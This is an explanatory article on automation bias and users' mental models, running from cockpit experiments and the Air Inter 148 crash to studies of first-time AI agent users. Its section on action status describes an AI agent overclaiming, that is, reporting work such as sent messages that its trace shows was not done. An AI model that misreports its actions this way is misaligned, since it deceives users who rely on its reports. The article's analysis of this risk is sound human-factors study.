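# Automation bias and users' mental models of AI: how people understand what an AI has done and what it only proposes

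## What automation bias and mental models are

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking other available information. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to explain and predict what it does. Researchers developed both ideas decades ago, studying automation bias in aircraft cockpits and other automated workplaces, and mental models in people using calculators and early computer software or solving reasoning puzzles. Both ideas now apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser, a file system or an email account. People often do not watch an agent work, so they have to figure out afterwards what it did and what it only suggested.

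### The status of an action

Suppose a user tells an agent with access to her calendar and email, "Move my Thursday meeting and tell the others." The request involves two actions that other people will notice, changing the calendar and sending a message. Each action has an action status at any moment, and she can be wrong about either status.

| Status | Where the action stands | How the user can be wrong |
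|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has suggested Friday at ten and drafted a note. Nothing has changed. | She reads the draft as a report and closes the window. On Thursday her colleagues sit in the meeting room without her. |
| Pending | The agent has prepared the change and is waiting for her approval. | She thinks the agent is still working, while the request sits unanswered in another tab. |
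| Done | The calendar entry has moved and the message has gone out. | She thinks she is still looking at a suggestion and types "Monday instead". Four people have already accepted Friday. |
| Claimed | The agent reports that it told everyone, whether or not it did. | She believes the report, although the message never reached two of the four. Or she doubts a true report and writes to everyone again. |

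Her "Monday instead" is a mode error, an action that would be right in one state of a system but is taken while the system is in another. It would have been a sensible reply to a proposal. When an action is still pending, there is usually an approval prompt, a request that the user allow one specific action before the agent takes it.

Unlike "proposed", "pending" and "done", which describe the state of the calendar and the outbox, "claimed" describes what the agent says on the screen. An action can therefore be both claimed and done, or claimed but never attempted. The claim may be the user's only evidence unless she opens her calendar. Many agents also display a trace, the record of their steps, which she could compare with the claim. An agent overclaims when it reports work that its trace shows it did not do.

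### Automation bias, complacency and trust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error means acting on automated advice that is wrong. For example, the agent recommends a meeting on Friday at ten, and the user accepts without checking her paper diary, which has a dentist's appointment at that hour. An omission error means missing a problem because the automation did not point it out, as when one colleague lives eight time zones away and the user assumes the time is fine because the agent didn't warn her. Both errors appeared in the early experiments on cockpit automation.

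The definition of automation bias requires that the user had something else to check. A user who relied on a wrong output because she had no diary, calendar or colleague to consult was unlucky and did not show the bias. The tendency is also hard to observe, because a user who blindly follows correct output makes no error. Her habit becomes visible only when the system is wrong.

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call much the same pair misuse and disuse, and add that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, a user checking a message drafted by an AI might read the list of recipients closely and skip the text.

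Complacency is too little monitoring. Researchers commonly test for it by checking whether people catch fewer malfunctions when a machine does a job than when they do it by hand. They disagree about how to separate complacency from automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct performance, and linked incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Under that division, an omission error counts as complacency. The wider usage, which puts both errors under automation bias, has the advantage of identifying the error without assuming its cause.

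The reason for automation bias is often unclear. Alberdi (2009) collected the competing labels in the literature, including "over-reliance" and "automation dependence", and argued that complacency is the right explanation less often than it seems. How people use a computer's help when deciding under uncertainty varies with the details of the case, their own skill and the design of the tool. The user who missed the time zone may have been inattentive, or she may have assumed, not unreasonably, that an agent able to read everyone's calendar would have flagged a meeting at two in the morning.

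Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it without acting on it. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) adopts Lee and See's definition of trust for automated driving, which is the attitude that a helper will further someone's goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A rival tradition treats trust as an intention. *Trust Us* combines these views in an account where people form an intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. So a user whose trust in her agent never changes may let it reschedule a weekly catch-up without checking, but still insist on reading every word that goes to a client. Her behavior may also differ from her intention, as when she has two minutes left before her train and accepts output from an agent she distrusts. Trust questionnaire scores are therefore weak evidence for or against automation bias.

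Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance on automation when complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding of it impractical. Most people who use an AI agent are in this position, which raises the question of what understanding they have instead of a complete one.

### Mental models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than events unfold, so that people can anticipate where a decision would lead. *Reasoning about possibilities* recounts his example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of geared shafts and a crank that gives the right tides but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea. More than 25 years later, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and others developed an independent theory, which began as an account of how people understand what they hear and read. In this theory,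 a mental model is iconic, meaning that its structure matches that of the situation as far as possible.

*Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* includes a puzzle in which A is left of B, B is right of C, and the reader must say where A is in relation to C. A reader may picture the row A, C, B. The row C, A, B fits equally well, but a single mental model holds only one arrangement. A user who reads "the meeting is on Friday at ten" plausibly does something similar, picturing either a proposal or a completed change when the sentence fits both.

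Johnson-Laird's work concerns reasoning in general. For the use of devices, the standard reference is the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), Norman writes that people form models of the things they interact with and use them to explain and predict. The models change with use. They need not be accurate, and usually are not, but they have to work well enough for the person to get a result.

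Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while they talked through what they were doing. They were reasonably experienced with their machines, but all of them were unsure which key cleared what, since the calculators held numbers in registers that the display did not show. They pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem on every type of calculator, although only the simplest type needed it. In the middle of a problem, one person hesitated to press it for fear of erasing too much. Another wrote her partial results on paper because she was afraid of what the memory button might do. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete, that people forget parts of them, and that people mix up similar devices. He also thought pressing CLEAR repeatedly was a sensible simplification, because the same rule works on every machine and users don't have to remember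 what each one needs.

These people were unsure about a state they could not see, much like a user who cannot tell whether her message has gone out. She cannot safely use their remedy, though, because an extra press of CLEAR is harmless, while an extra "send" puts a second message in everybody's inbox.

### Functional and structural models

A user's mental model of a system can be functional, covering what the system does, or structural, covering how it works inside. UC Irvine's *Mental models* describes functional models as good for everyday use and structural models as good for breakdowns but difficult to acquire from use alone. Some users have neither. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report for the US National Research Council, describes people who printed files on a university computer by typing two lines of near-nonsense they had memorized. The report uses a stricter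 standard for a mental model, under which the user understands what the system contains, how it works and why, well enough to try out an action mentally before choosing it.

A user with a functional model of the meeting request might think, "If I ask it to move a meeting, it changes the calendar and emails the people invited." This is usually enough. A structural model would include how a typical agent combines a language model, which produces text, with tools that the model can call. The calendar tool either changes the entry or returns an error. The language model then writes the closing summary, which can differ from what the tools returned. A user who knows this understands how an agent can claim an action that wasn't done. The functional model alone doesn't explain how this could happen, and a user won't learn it from requests that succeed.

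Functional models can also be wrong in harmful ways. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in a .gitignore file, which tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out of the project's history. If the agent can read them, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. The programmer seems to be carrying a rule over from one tool to another, as Norman saw people do with calculators.

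The user's model also differs from the designer's. In Norman's notation, the designers and teachers of a system *t* have a conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, which ought to be accurate, consistent and complete. The user has a mental model, *M(t)*. A researcher who studies the user has only a conception of that mental model, *C(M(t))*, which is why measuring a user's understanding is a problem in its own right. Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models*, following Norman, explains that designers can convey their model to the user only through the "system image", the product as she encounters it, and she may interpret it differently from how they intended.

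AI agents make this arrangement harder to maintain. Sanchez and colleagues point out that such systems are opaque by design and adaptive, and that they increasingly act on users' behalf across files, applications and the web. Users also encounter the agent's own messages, which no designer wrote. Norman held that the states in a person's mental model should correspond to system states the person can observe. If a proposal and a completed change look alike in the chat window, even a careful user has little basis for telling them apart.

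### How the two problems interact

A wrong mental model can produce automation bias. For example, a user who believes that the agent writes its closing summary by reading the calendar sees no reason to check the summary against the calendar herself. In Norman's account, people revise their models by interacting with the system. Checking is the part of that interaction most likely to reveal a contradiction. Without it, she counts every summary she accepts as a success, even the false ones. When a colleague complains that no message came, she may well blame the colleague's spam filter. A wrong model can also sustain underreliance, because someone convinced that agents always mishandle calendars never delegates a meeting and so never sees an agent schedule one correctly.

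Automation bias and mistaken mental models also occur separately. A software engineer who builds agents may know exactly how a false claim arises and still click "approve" on the fortieth prompt of the afternoon without reading it. Norman's calculator users likewise kept cautious habits they knew were unnecessary, because the habits saved mental effort. With approval prompts, however, the effortless habit is to say yes. Conversely, a clerk with quite mistaken ideas about the agent may come to no harm because her office requires her to check every change against the calendar.

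The right remedy depends on which problem a user has. Teaching the engineer how agents work would tell him nothing new. He might benefit more from cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they accept AI output, for example by asking for their own answer first. The user who misunderstands the summary could think hard and still see no reason to open the calendar.

### Systems that advise and systems that act

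The harm either problem can do depends on which part of the job the machine has taken over. An older scheme ranked automation on a single ten-level scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another.

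In the meeting request, the agent acquires information by reading the calendars and analyses it by finding the hours when everyone is free. It selects an action by choosing Friday at ten, and carries it out by changing the entry and sending the message. If the agent runs the first three stages alone and then shows an approval prompt, the user can still decide whether the fourth goes ahead. A diagnostic program that suggests a disease to a doctor stops at the second or third stage, and the doctor does the rest.

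When a system only advises, users can usually tell whether an action has been taken. The system's output is a proposal, and there is no prescription until the doctor writes one. A user can make a commission error only by taking a deliberate step. Once the system also carries out actions (the fourth stage), an action may be pending, done or only claimed to be done, and a user can suffer the consequences of wrong output simply because she didn't check her calendar.

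## Pilots and cockpit automation: the first experiments

By the 1980s, some computers in airliner cockpits advised the crew, for instance by displaying a message about an engine fire, and others flew the aircraft. Researchers could therefore study both how pilots followed bad advice and how they lost track of what a machine was doing.

### Students with an imperfect aid

In their 1999 paper, *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have caught without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the paper as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, explains how the experiment worked.

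Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, which needed constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half of the students had an on-screen monitoring aid that displayed a message for each event and recommended a response. The others had only the map and the gauges.

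The flights contained 100 events, and the aid was right about 88 of them. It displayed nothing for six, where students could make omission errors, and a wrong instruction for another six, where they could make commission errors. The researchers told the students in advance that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
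|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid displayed nothing (of 6) | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed almost none of the six unannounced events, so the events were easy to see for anyone looking, but students with the aid missed two in five. They also followed about two in three of the aid's six wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

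On average, these students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Both kinds of error were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the map and gauges.

If every event counts the same, the students were still better off with the aid than without it. Its users gave about eleven more correct responses on the events it got right and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. A student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, almost exactly the group's average. The conclusion could easily change if some events mattered more than others, for example if one of the six unannounced events were an engine fire.

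In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member to help with the monitoring made no difference to omission or commission errors, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every message. Students who learned about the two errors and how to prevent them followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, without explaining the errors, had no reliable effect. None of the remedies reduced omission errors.

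### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays, rather than students earning course credit, who have little at stake and no flying experience. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the researchers reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would help them confirm an engine fire. During the flight, the warning system displayed a false fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

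The pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it. When they described how they had made their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Interviews after the event are therefore a poor way to find out whether someone checked, because a pilot who sincerely recalls confirming signals will report that she verified the warning.

Mosier and colleagues also varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link in a later analysis, so it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible.

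The result would be easier to interpret with a matching group of pilots who had no warning computer. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that comes closer to this comparison. In that study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

Mosier argues in *Searching for Coherence in a Correspondence World* that computerised cockpits also require pilots to shift from intuition towards analysis when they check information. Pilots cannot look at the engine, so they must work out whether the displays agree with one another (coherence) to reach a true conclusion about the aircraft (correspondence). With the false fire message, this meant comparing it with the five other indicators before touching the engine controls.

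### Mode error

A fire message leaves the decision to the pilot. When a computer is flying, the pilot also needs to know its mode, the setting that determines what it controls and how it uses the numbers she enters. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well 20 airline pilots understood the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly a programmed route. Fourteen had experience of such cockpits and six were finishing their training. Each flew a one-hour simulated trip in which the researchers included some unusual situations.

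Most pilots handled routine tasks such as changing the route without difficulty. They did much worse when the researchers asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle is still driving the engines to takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the automatic throttle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it did not know why it mattered.

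Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator vanished from a display the pilots were looking at, and some took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to show that something has gone wrong.

Seven pilots also entered a new target, such as an altitude, but failed to engage a mode that would fly to it. The computer stored the target and the aircraft carried on as before, which surprised the pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that the pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would understand a new target as an instruction to fly to it.

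Sarter and Woods traced these problems to gaps in the pilots' mental models and to displays that made the computer's state hard to follow. Each makes the other worse, since a pilot who gets little feedback about what the system is doing has few chances to correct her picture of it. Many of the pilots did not know they had these gaps, and one commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

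Earlier research on mode error had mostly dealt with simple devices such as word processors, which changed state only when the user did something. A flight computer can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude. Even a deliberate input can change the mode indirectly. Sarter and Woods discuss a 1990 crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the new selection activated "open descent", a mode that set the engines to idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

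Sarter and Woods proposed the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track what automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Barshi, citing work as recent as 2024, writes that aviation still struggles with the supervisory role that automation gives to pilots.

### Air Inter Flight 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, the crew had planned to approach one runway but accepted a different approach late in the flight. The captain then briefed a 3.3-degree descent.

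The autopilot could hold either a descent angle or a descent rate. The pilots set both with the same control and read both in the same small window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". A label near the digits showed which mode was active. The approach called for a descent of about 800 feet per minute, but the aircraft went down at 3,300. It hit the ground about 45 seconds after the descent began.

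The leading explanation is that the crew made a mode error, entering 33 for an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was set to descent rate. Two pieces of evidence support this, and the first is stronger.

The recorders had not stored the mode, and the voice recording did not reveal it. France's Commission of Investigation into the crash therefore simulated the end of the flight in both modes and compared the results with the recorded data. In angle mode, even the steepest angle the pilots could have selected produced a descent of only about 3,050 feet per minute. The simulation in rate mode fitted the data better, including the moment when the autopilot began to level off the aircraft's downward acceleration. The Commission concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in rate mode.

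The Commission of Investigation wrote in *Direct Causes of the Accident*, which the FAA has made available in English, that it could not establish the reason for the steep descent "with any degree of certainty". It rated a misunderstanding about the mode, or a mistake in setting the value, as "quite probable", and a fault in the control unit as "very improbable". The FAA's own account describes the mode error as "highly probable", which is stronger than the Commission's wording.

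Whatever started the descent, the crew had several signs that it was wrong. The aircraft was descending four times too fast, its nose was abnormally low and its speed was rising. The Commission of Investigation blamed their failure to notice partly on poor communication and skipped checks. A sudden rush of work had also led both pilots to concentrate on lining up with the runway, leaving the vertical path entirely to the autopilot. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted them.

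In its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface*, the Commission of Investigation accepted that lapses in cross-checking could recur "whatever the level of training may be". It recommended a display that pilots could not misread, because a crew glancing at the existing one could form "a wrong mental picture" of the automation. Later A320 displays added two zeros to the descent rate, so 3,300 feet per minute appears as "-3300".

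### Why monitoring is difficult

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial process control. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automated part and take over if it fails.

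Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour. Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice, and operators usually have to take over in unusual situations, which require more skill than normal running. An operator also cannot easily check the computer's decisions as it makes them if it was installed because it decides faster than she can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training.

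The pilots whom Sarter and Woods tested fit this pattern, since they handled routine tasks well and unusual ones badly. But the study cannot show that automation had eroded their skills, because some pilots may never have learned how the system behaved in rare situations.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), explained both complacency and automation bias through attention. A person with several tasks has to divide her attention among them, and when a machine reliably handles one, she gives it less attention and gives more to the tasks she still has to do herself. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages her to check it even less. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that complacency appears mainly when people have several tasks at once, and that it affects experts as well as beginners.

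The attention account seems to fit Air Inter 148, where two busy pilots watched their horizontal position while the autopilot handled the descent. Skitka's students also had a continuous joystick task to attend to. The account also covers people who do look. Parasuraman and Manzey described cases in which people examined information that contradicted an automated recommendation but followed the recommendation anyway, apparently because they had not properly taken in what they saw. Making someone open a second screen would not necessarily help in those cases.

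They concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Skitka's second experiment supports a slightly less pessimistic view, since students who had learned about the two errors followed fewer wrong instructions, though still more than two in six.

### When checking is worth its cost

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". They argued that missing a failure does not by itself prove that someone was monitoring too little. A person with several things to watch should check a reliable system only occasionally, so she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To call her complacent, a researcher has to work out how often she should have checked and show that she checked less often.

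A simple calculation shows why rare checking can be sensible. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of a check. If a check always finds the error in time, it is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that a check takes half a minute and an uncaught error takes an hour to put right.

| How often the system is wrong | Average time saved by a check | Worth half a minute? |
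|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3 minutes | Yes |
| 1 in 120 | 30 seconds | Breaks even |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | No |

If one output in 1,000 is wrong, checking all 1,000 would take 500 minutes and save 60. A user who never checks is therefore acting sensibly, even though she will miss every failure. An experimenter who staged one failure and saw her miss it could easily call her complacent.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends as much on the stakes as on reliability. If an uncaught error wastes 20 hours instead of one, each check saves an average of 72 seconds even at an error rate of one in 1,000, so checking is worthwhile again. A check that catches only half of the errors saves half as much time.

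Moray and Inagaki's objection is partly persuasive for the student experiment. Looking away from the joystick task made that task harder, missing an event had no real consequences, and students with the aid scored higher overall than those without it. But the students thought the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, and the gauges were on the same screen. The experiment does not specify how much a missed event or a glance away matters, so it cannot show whether the students checked the gauges too little.

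The objection is weaker for the pilots who received the false fire message. Shutting down an engine is a serious step, and the pilots themselves judged that the message was not enough to justify it, so by their own standard they should have checked.

The calculation is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires a fairly good estimate of how often the system is wrong, and people get that estimate largely by checking. A user who stopped checking after twenty good results has learned very little about whether the error rate is one in 50 or one in 5,000.

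### From cockpits to software that acts

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw lessons for AI from incidents at Boeing and Airbus and from cases involving Tesla cars and military air defence. Some of the cockpit findings should carry over well. People who write code, emails or reports with an AI agent usually have other work to do, so the attention account applies to them too. Designers of status displays face a problem much like that of the A320's two descent modes in any product where a draft and a sent message look nearly the same. Adding "Verify" to every message did not help students in a simulator, so a similar reminder in a coding tool may do little to change how people approve its actions.

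It is risky to apply the numbers from pilot studies to people using AI agents, because the two groups differ in training and time pressure. The experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's study had flown an average of more than 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, while many people start using an AI agent with no training. This could make them worse than pilots at catching errors. But they often don't have to act within seconds and can read a message twice before sending it, which could make them better.

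A flight computer also has a fixed set of modes. They can interact in confusing ways, but a pilot can study them in advance and practise switching between them. An AI agent takes requests in ordinary language, and the same request may lead it to suggest a change one time and make it the next. Its error rate can vary between tasks and when the developer updates the model, so users who rely on their experience with last month's version may misjudge *p*.

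Aircraft must also be certified before they carry passengers. According to the Commission of Investigation, the authorities checked the A320's cockpit against rules requiring clear displays and an indication of the active mode. For general requirements such as preventing confusion, they relied on the judgement of experienced pilots, who tried the cockpit in realistic scenarios. They approved the window that displayed "-33" and "-3.3". AI agents for general office work usually reach users without a comparable outside test of whether people can tell what the agent is doing.

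## How new users of AI agents come to understand them

New users of an AI agent usually start typing and work out what it does from what happens next. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people do this for the first time.

### Thirty-one first-time users

The participants lived in the United States and were aged 18 to over 65. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each spent an hour on a video call, with 20 minutes for each of two tasks, and thought aloud while working. The researchers drew the tasks from a set of three: planning a three-day holiday with flights and somewhere to stay, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on education, health or career. They had checked that the agents could do all three.

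The agents were Manus and OpenAI's Operator, two commercial products that can each use their own computer to open websites, click and type. The user types a request into a chat and can watch the agent's screen. Manus lists its planned steps and logs every action. Operator displays much less. A circle pulses while it processes a request, and then the whole reply appears at once. Both have a "Take Over" button that gives the user control of the agent's mouse and keyboard.

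The interviewer kept asking participants what they thought was happening and what they expected next, but generally did not explain the interface, so the sessions are a good record of people's guesses. They cannot show that agents confuse people more than chatbots do, because no participant did the tasks with a chatbot.

Most participants completed their tasks reasonably well and liked the agents. Average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the task and the agent, and participants gave generous ratings even when a task failed. Shome and colleagues suspect that novelty explains part of this generosity. A company that relied on satisfaction scores alone could easily miss how little its users understood.

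Participants built their mental models mainly from outcomes because the interfaces gave them few clear cues in advance. This made the first prompt the hardest to write.

### The first prompt

Many participants hesitated before sending a prompt because they could not predict what it would lead the agent to do and worried about getting a lot of unnecessary work. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling". One man said, "You've got to sit there and make sure that your initial prompt is perfect."

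Some participants believed they had to break the task into steps and give the agent one at a time, so they typed only the first step. The agent treated that step as the whole task, and the participants felt trapped.

Suppose a woman planning a holiday types "Find me flights to Lisbon", meaning to ask about hotels next. This works well with a chatbot, which answers in seconds. An agent may instead open several travel sites, compare fares and write up its findings, all for what she considers a fifth of the job. Her plan is sensible, but she assumes her message opens a conversation, when the agent treats it as the full description of a job.

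She could add the hotel while the agent works, because Manus accepts new prompts during a task and displays a message inviting them. But some participants missed the message, and others feared that writing again would derail the agent or lose its progress.

Other participants instead wrote long, detailed prompts to stop the agent from going astray. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis et al., 2026) examines people's mental models when they communicate long-running work to humans and to AI, including a related choice between giving a direction with the route left open and fixing the route in advance. First-time users have to make a similar choice without knowing how well the agent works out the steps itself.

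The man who wanted a perfect first prompt had also assumed that he must supply source material for his slides, and was pleasantly surprised to find that the agent did the research itself. Another participant came to treat the agent "as if it were an administrative assistant". Both had learned something true, but only by trial and error, and Shome and colleagues found that this kind of learning stayed incomplete and specific to the task.

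### Knowing who has to act next

Operator has no slide-making program, so it tried to use Google Slides, which requires an account. It repeatedly asked participants to take over. They were supposed to sign in and then return control, but some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One woman said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

The agent needed one small action from her to continue with the slides, but she read the request as a refusal. An approval prompt at least names an action and lets the user answer yes or no. This request named only the "Take Over" button, so she had to work out how much of the job she would be taking on.

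Failures were even harder to recognise. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website's bot defences blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many participants did not notice that anything had gone wrong. "I didn't realize it was failing," said one man, who blamed his own ignorance. Others blamed the websites or their own computers' security settings.

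These explanations affect what people do later. If a slide-making site blocks agents, a user who knows this will choose a different site next time, while one who blames her own laptop may spend the evening changing its settings and then send the agent back to the same site.

Some of these findings will soon be out of date. A newer agent may get past the websites that stopped Operator, or display a clear message when it cannot. Shome and colleagues argue that users will still have to delegate, supervise, intervene and recover from errors, however capable the agent. A more capable agent could make the misunderstanding at the first step worse, since it would do more work before the user noticed.

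### Earlier software and human helpers

Until new users see an AI agent's first result, they can only understand it through their experience of other things. For most people, the closest is a search engine.

Brachman and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people from a large international technology company who used an agentic chatbot to look up information. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*, an article about their study, reports that 17 of the 24 talked about search when they described the system, and only nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. Thinking of the chatbot as search is partly right, because it does look things up. But a search engine lists existing pages, while a language model writes new text that can differ from the pages it draws on. Someone who thinks only of search has little reason to check the chatbot's text against those pages.

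More experience does not necessarily produce a more useful mental model. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 people who had used chatbots for search regularly over the past year. The participants rated their own technical knowledge at about eight out of ten on average, and many had studied design or computer science, but most had models too abstract to explain any single search. Some pictured the chatbot's information both as a mass of text and as an orderly database. A person can hold both ideas without difficulty until she has to explain why a particular answer left out a source she expected.

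These participants worried about the chatbot's limitations, some of them imaginary, and compensated by combining it with ordinary web search. This is a sensible habit for someone with a vague mental model of the system, but it works less well when an agent has already acted, for example by booking a flight.

The other familiar model for an agent is a person. Some pilots already treated a flight computer somewhat like a colleague, and an agent's fluent English encourages this much more strongly. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people often assumed that chatbots had "read" and "understood" the sources they linked to. A person who cites an article has usually read it, but readers can't safely assume the same of a chatbot.

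People who think of an agent as a human assistant also expect it to ask questions. A good assistant booking a hotel would ask whether you want one bed or two, and one participant in the study by Shome and colleagues complained that the agent never asked him this. Another was waiting for it to request more information about her slides. Users like these can easily assume, when the agent asks nothing, that it has everything it needs.

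How other people talk about AI also affects these beliefs. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people short videos that presented language models as companions, tools or machines. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models. The tool and machine videos changed people's attitudes but not their beliefs about those capacities, perhaps because many viewers already thought of the models as tools or machines. If so, the result provides little evidence about whether a short video could correct someone who already believes her agent understands her.

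### First impressions and later results

The order in which a new user sees a system's successes and failures matters. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (Nourani et al., 2021) tested this. Participants used an AI tool that recognised activities in cooking videos, and had to decide whether the people in them were following kitchen rules. Some participants saw the tool's strengths first, and others saw its weaknesses first.

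People who saw the tool's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors because they trusted their own judgement, but they underestimated what the tool could do. The first group had a more accurate picture of the tool's abilities but still accepted its output when it was wrong.

A new user's first task for an agent is often easy, such as one the developer suggests on the opening screen. Operator's start page, for instance, offered a grid of sample tasks. If the cooking-video result carries over to agents, starting with easy tasks is pleasant but doesn't teach users caution well.

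Later outcomes could correct a user's mistaken first understanding of an agent, but only if the user can tell good outcomes from bad ones. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*, many of the chatbot users studied by Brachman and colleagues judged answers by simple features such as length rather than by the credibility of the sources, and were highly confident in wrong answers. By contrast, one participant in the agent study learned something about Manus by noticing that it had recommended courses that did not exist, which a less careful reader of the table would have missed.

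### What the system shows about itself

Users also get information about an agent from its buttons, logs and messages. To test how much this information helps, Degachi and colleagues built four versions of a search chatbot. The first showed only the answer. The second added a list of sources, and the third also showed the query the system had sent to the search engine. The fourth added a yes-or-no line saying whether the response was in the source documents.

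The additions made individual searches easier to interpret only for people whose mental models were already more complete. This makes sense, because a rewritten query is informative only to someone who knows that the system rewrites queries. The extra information also made people less satisfied with the chatbot. Degachi and colleagues recruited only 16 participants, through their own contacts, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

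In the study by Brachman and colleagues, 16 of the 24 chatbot users wanted more detail about how the system worked, and 11 of those 16 opened the details it provided. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* treats this as low. It seems fairly high for an optional panel, although people may be more diligent when a researcher is studying them.

In Apple's study *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, a researcher secretly played the part of a web agent while 20 participants supervised it. This Wizard-of-Oz method let the team choose what went wrong and when. Participants experienced ordinary runs, runs with errors and runs with risky actions, while the researcher probed their reactions. heise online's *Apple Study* reports that people preferred a less powerful agent they could see into over a more powerful one they could not.

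That preference seems to conflict with the lower satisfaction that Degachi and colleagues found, though the stakes may explain the difference. A reader who wants a quick answer may find a list of queries tiresome, but a shopper has good reason to want every detail as an agent nears the payment page. Among the participants who used Manus and Operator, some wanted to follow the agent's progress and others wanted only the result. Both groups found the logs hard to read because important steps looked the same as trivial ones.

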